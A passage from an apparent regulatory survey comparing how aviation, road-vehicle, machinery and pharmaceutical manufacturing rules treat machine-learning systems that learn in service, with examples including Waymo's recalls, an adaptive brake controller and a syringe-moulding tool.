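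Issue 02 also left out reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which a system has full authority to act while people monitor it remotely or not at all. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 for comment until 12 August. The announcement lists both subjects as additions but does not list online learning.

Adding reinforcement learning to a rule's scope doesn't by itself allow online learning, because the term describes how a model learns, not when. For example, a controller that steers aircraft along taxiways could learn by trial and error in a simulator for a month and then stay fixed for years.

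According to mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the proposal's opening chapters, applicants could also collect service experience in "shadow operations". If a system was shown to make flying safer overall, EASA could lower its required assurance level by one grade, but never for the most catastrophic failures. Both ideas would help the maker of a frozen model more than the maker of an online learner, because most of an online learner's service record comes from versions that no longer exist.

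EASA has also begun to turn its guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025, it published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, to apply the AI Act's requirements in aviation. According to 120magl's *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, an article on a website for drone pilots, the proposal's exclusions include online learning systems and systems whose failure could be catastrophic. The exclusion leaves the maker of an online learner without an agreed way to show that the system is acceptable, though it doesn't ban such systems. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would adapt the general requirements to each branch of aviation.

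The UK's aviation regulator, the CAA, likewise states in a special condition that the current specifications for small aeroplanes don't adequately cover machine learning. A special condition is an extra requirement for a design that the ordinary specifications don't fit.

The aviation industry's own standard probably won't cover online learning, since committee members have described the first edition as limited to supervised learning done offline. A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, has been writing the standard under the numbers ARP6983 and ED-324. EASA's 2024 paper described it as work in progress, and Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, still listed the committee but no finished standard.

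A retrained model on an aircraft counts as a change to the approved design. EASA generally approves major changes itself, while a design organisation it has approved can usually sign off minor ones. EASA explains that in air traffic control, the authority approves the complete change, including hardware, software, procedures and staff. The organisation that directs the traffic must assess the safety of the change. Suppliers of supporting services, such as communications, must show that the service will behave as specified and continue to do so.

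The rules may be looser for tools used on the ground. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) suggested that an AI tool may need no formal qualification if a person fully and independently verifies its outputs. A program that looks for cracks in X-ray images of wing parts could, in principle, keep learning as long as an inspector also examined every image. If inspectors skipped the images the program had cleared, it would need qualification in proportion to the risk.

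### Road vehicles

Carmakers use several safety standards together. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448 covers hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough, such as a camera that can't pick out a pedestrian at dusk. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for safety-critical components that contain an AI model. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but a carmaker that ignored them would struggle to defend itself after an accident.

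An AI component can receive too little attention even when a company follows ISO 26262. The standard grades a hazard by how severe it is, how often people are exposed to it and how easily a driver can control it, as Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues at the chip maker Qualcomm explain in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). A hazard with a low combined grade is labelled QM, for quality management, and carries no safety integrity requirements. The paper gives the example of a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. Software that processes camera images helps decide which roads are suitable.

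An analysis under ISO 26262 rated unintended activation of a driver-assistance feature as QM (quality management), because the driver remains responsible for the car. An analysis of the same feature under ISO 21448 found that if the software wrongly judged a road suitable, the driver might let go of the wheel when the car needed steering, and somebody could be severely injured. A carmaker that relied on the QM rating alone might retrain this software and release it after ordinary quality checks. An impact analysis for a learned component therefore needs to consider what the component's errors can cause, whatever its rating.

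UN Regulation 156, which the EU has applied to all new cars since July 2024, sets binding rules for software updates. It requires a carmaker to have an audited system for managing them, with a certificate that lasts at most three years. Before each release, the carmaker must determine whether the update affects any system that the authorities have approved and, if it does, take the change to the approval authority. If the installation fails, the car must be able to restore the previous version or enter a safe state. If installing an update while driving could be unsafe, the car must prevent driving during the installation.

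Regulation 156 defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, including a change to its configuration parameters. A retrained network fits this definition, but an online learner changes its parameters without a package, so the carmaker has no new version to assess or submit. The regulation doesn't forbid online learning, but it provides no way to approve the result.

In practice, approval probably depends on how much the system can change. Cars already estimate how slippery the road is and adjust their braking, and authorities approve such a function together with its range of behaviour. An authority could treat an adaptive brake controller like the truck's in the same way, but it would have much less reason to accept a perception network that changed its own weights.

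The UN has also been preparing a regulation specifically for automated driving. The draft that its working party on automated vehicles approved in January 2026 requires a safety case, an audited safety management system and in-service monitoring. Monitoring would help a manufacturer detect that a learning system had become worse, but only after the changed system was in use on the road.

### A recall from crash to new release

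The United States has no approval step before an update. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and if they find a safety defect they have to recall the vehicles, even when the remedy is a download. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published the dates of its first recall:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 11 December 2023 | Two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same towed pickup truck, a few minutes apart |
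| 20 December 2023 | Waymo starts installing corrected software, after testing it |
| 12 January 2024 | The whole fleet has the new version |
| February 2024 | Waymo announces a recall of the old version, covering 444 vehicles |

The pickup was facing backwards and sat at an angle to the tow truck, across two lanes. The software predicted its movement incorrectly. The second crash illustrates a systematic failure. If the first car could have learnt online from its crash and shared the lesson within minutes, the second might have avoided the crash. But a correction made that quickly would have reached the other cars before anyone had tested how it affected their predictions for ordinary traffic.

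Waymo took nine days to make and test the correction before it began installing it, and the whole fleet was updated 32 days after the crashes. Nine days is too short to gather much statistical evidence. Even if all 444 cars had run the new version in shadow mode around the clock, they would have logged only about 96,000 hours. That many hours without a failure would rule out only failure rates above about 31 per million hours. Evidence for such a quick release has to come mainly from simulation, tests of the particular fault and regression tests on recorded drives.

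A correction can also pass a release process without fully working. In December 2025 Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles because their software could let them drive past stopped school buses. Waymo had already updated the software in November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations afterwards. Because each car's software version was known, investigators could at least tell which violations happened after the update.

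### Machinery

The driverless warehouse truck is a machine, so EU machinery law applies to it. A 2006 directive, which predates modern machine learning, applies until the Machinery Regulation of 2023 replaces it on 20 January 2027. The regulation is directly binding in every member state.

The new regulation lists safety components with fully or partly "self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. The manufacturer of a listed component has to involve an independent body in assessing it. The reason given in the preamble is that opacity, autonomy, connectivity and dependence on data may make harm much more likely and more severe.

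It is unclear whether a frozen network counts as self-evolving. The term could cover only systems that keep changing in service, which would exempt the truck's depth network from the requirement, or it could also cover behaviour that developed through training. The broader reading fits the stated reason for the requirement better, because a frozen network is just as opaque as one that is still learning. A truck manufacturer would be wise to plan for an outside assessment in either case.

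The regulation allows learning in service but requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including during the learning phase. The risk assessment must also cover foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution. A self-evolving machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

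The adaptive brake controller fits these conditions well because its designers verified its whole range before release. TR 5469's example table would rule out this kind of learning inside a safety-related system, so the binding law may be more permissive here than the voluntary guidance. The depth network couldn't meet the regulation's conditions because nobody can verify every change it might make to itself.

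The regulation also requires a manufacturer to enable a log of the safety software versions it uploads after the sale, and to keep that log available for five years after each upload. For self-evolving systems, data about safety-related decisions must be kept for one year. To explain a learnt decision, this data would need to include the parameters in use at the time. Storing the brake controller's single four-byte parameter ten times a second would take about 1.3 gigabytes a year. Storing the depth network's parameters once a second would take several terabytes a day.

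A machine in service does not need a new assessment for updates that its manufacturer planned. A later change that the manufacturer did not foresee may be a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to need new protective measures. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's legal duties, as under the AI Act.

Technical guidance for machine builders lags behind the law. The technical report ISO/TR 22100-5 (ISO, 2021) describes how to include machine learning in a machine's risk assessment, but only for learning designed to act within specific limits. It does not cover learning designed to go beyond those limits, where the effects may be unpredictable, or safety systems that use AI, such as safety-related sensors. The report could therefore help with the truck's route planner, if the planner has fixed limits, but not with the depth network,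 even if the network is frozen.

### Pharmaceutical production

Medicine manufacturers in the EU must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP). The EU publishes detailed GMP guidelines, which aren't law but have considerable force because inspectors work from them. Annex 22 of these guidelines will cover artificial intelligence.

Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* reports that Annex 22 was still a draft on 4 November 2026. The public consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) expected a final text by the end of 2026.

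The draft covers critical applications, which are those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that are static, meaning they don't change in use, and deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same input. A language model with frozen weights that picks its words partly at random is static but not deterministic, so it "should not be used in critical GMP applications". The draft is therefore stricter than a ban on online learning. Müller and colleagues attribute the caution about dynamic models to concern that a model might update itself without human verification and so affect product quality or patients.

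EMA may relax this position. GMP Publishing (2026) reports that many commenters wanted the rules to depend on a system's risk and intended use instead of prohibiting particular technologies. According to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*, the agency is reassessing the exclusion of dynamic and probabilistic models and organised a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to ask experts how manufacturers could control such models.

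Müller and colleagues argue for allowing some dynamic systems, partly because static models can drift. Their syringe line shows how a company might work within the draft. The learning tool adjusts the moulding machine's settings, which affects the product. But the line still inspects every syringe automatically, as it did before, so they classify the tool as having no direct effect on quality, which by this reasoning means it isn't a critical application.

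The argument is reasonable but depends on how good the inspection is. Suppose the line makes a million syringes, of which one in 1,000 is defective, and the inspection misses one in 100 of the defective ones. Ten defective syringes get through. If the tool learnt settings that made one syringe in 100 defective, the same inspection would let 100 through. The inspection might also miss a new kind of defect, such as a stress in the plastic that causes a crack months later.

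The syringe line has other protections against this. The tool may apply only settings within ranges that the company has already validated and registered with the authorities. Müller and colleagues recommend that if a model moves out of specification, the system should switch to a stable model that doesn't learn, and that people should find the cause before learning resumes. They also cite industry guidance that calls for tests of the learning behaviour itself and for clear triggers that stop it. On the syringe line, the tool reduced the variation in output between shifts by 30%, which is useful for the factory but is weak evidence about rare defects.

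The draft allows a company to test a model less if a person checks its output. The company then has to state that person's responsibility in the model's intended use and monitor how consistently they perform, as it would for any manual task. In some cases this may mean reviewing every output. The draft also requires a model to perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the company first needs to measure how well people do the job.

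Reviewing every output isn't always enough. In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a company that used AI to grade the seriousness of production problems. Quality staff approved each grade, and each looked sensible. When they compared several months of results, they noticed that the tool had never graded a problem at one packaging site above medium, although some should have been high. The model had learnt from a site that made sterile products, and it relied on words such as "sterile". The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it wasn't trained on.

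This could have happened without any change to the model's parameters, so reviewing only the model before release would not have revealed it. With an online learner, the quality staff would have found the pattern even harder to detect, because it might have shifted before they had enough results to see it.

The company updates a static model in the factory through its change control procedure. Staff assess the change and test the new version against expert-approved acceptance criteria before putting it into use. In the EU, a qualified person must also certify each batch of medicine before it goes on sale, which provides another chance to catch mistakes.

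### Why the rules differ

| Sector | Main texts and their force | Learning in operation | Reason given | How an update reaches the field |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aviation | EASA's concept paper (guidance) and NPA 2025-07 (proposal) | Outside the scope of Issue 02, and excluded from the proposal according to 120magl | None in Issue 02's statement of scope | As an approved change to the aircraft design or air traffic system |
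| Road vehicles | UN Regulation 156 (binding in the EU) and ISO/PAS 8800 (voluntary) | Regulation 156 has no procedure for approving it | None | As an identified release, which goes to the approval authority if it affects an approved system |
| Machinery | Machinery Regulation (binding from 20 January 2027) and ISO/TR 22100-5 (guidance) | Possible within limits set in the risk assessment | For outside assessment: opacity, dependence on data, autonomy and connectivity | As a logged version, with a new assessment if the change is a substantial modification |
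| Pharmaceutical production | Annex 22 (draft) | Not in critical applications, though EMA is reconsidering | Unverified changes could affect product quality or patients | Through the factory's change control |

The severity of possible harm only partly explains these differences between the rules. An airliner crash can kill hundreds of people, while a warehouse truck seldom kills more than one, which fits aviation's stricter approach. But EASA's paper leaves out online learning even for functions with little effect on safety, and a bad batch of medicine can harm more people than a faulty warehouse truck. The maturity of the methods also seems to matter. EASA's restrictions on frozen models reflect its limited experience, and it says it will revisit them.

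How easily people can take the equipment out of service also matters. A factory can stop a moulding machine or hold a batch in storage for a week, and a truck can usually stop in an aisle. A car needs somewhere safe to stop, and an aircraft must keep flying until it reaches a runway. A learning system is easier to limit when the equipment can simply stop as a fallback, which may be why machinery law can rely on fixed limits.

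An error learnt by the syringe tool stays on one production line, whereas an error in a car release reaches every car that installs it. But a large fleet also produces enough data for engineers to retrain centrally, and they can then release a correction quickly, as Waymo did in nine days. A taxi company therefore has less to gain from letting each car learn separately than a factory whose machine has its own pattern of wear.

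The clearest difference is whether anyone can check the result before it can hurt somebody. The company can inspect a syringe after the learning system has acted, but nobody can inspect a driverless car's steering command before the car turns. A pilot may have a few seconds to notice an error, and EASA warned the conference that just putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. The argument for letting the syringe line's tool learn in service depends on this inspection. If the company relied on the tool's good record and no longer inspected every syringe, the tool would directly affect product quality, and the draft would no longer allow it to learn.
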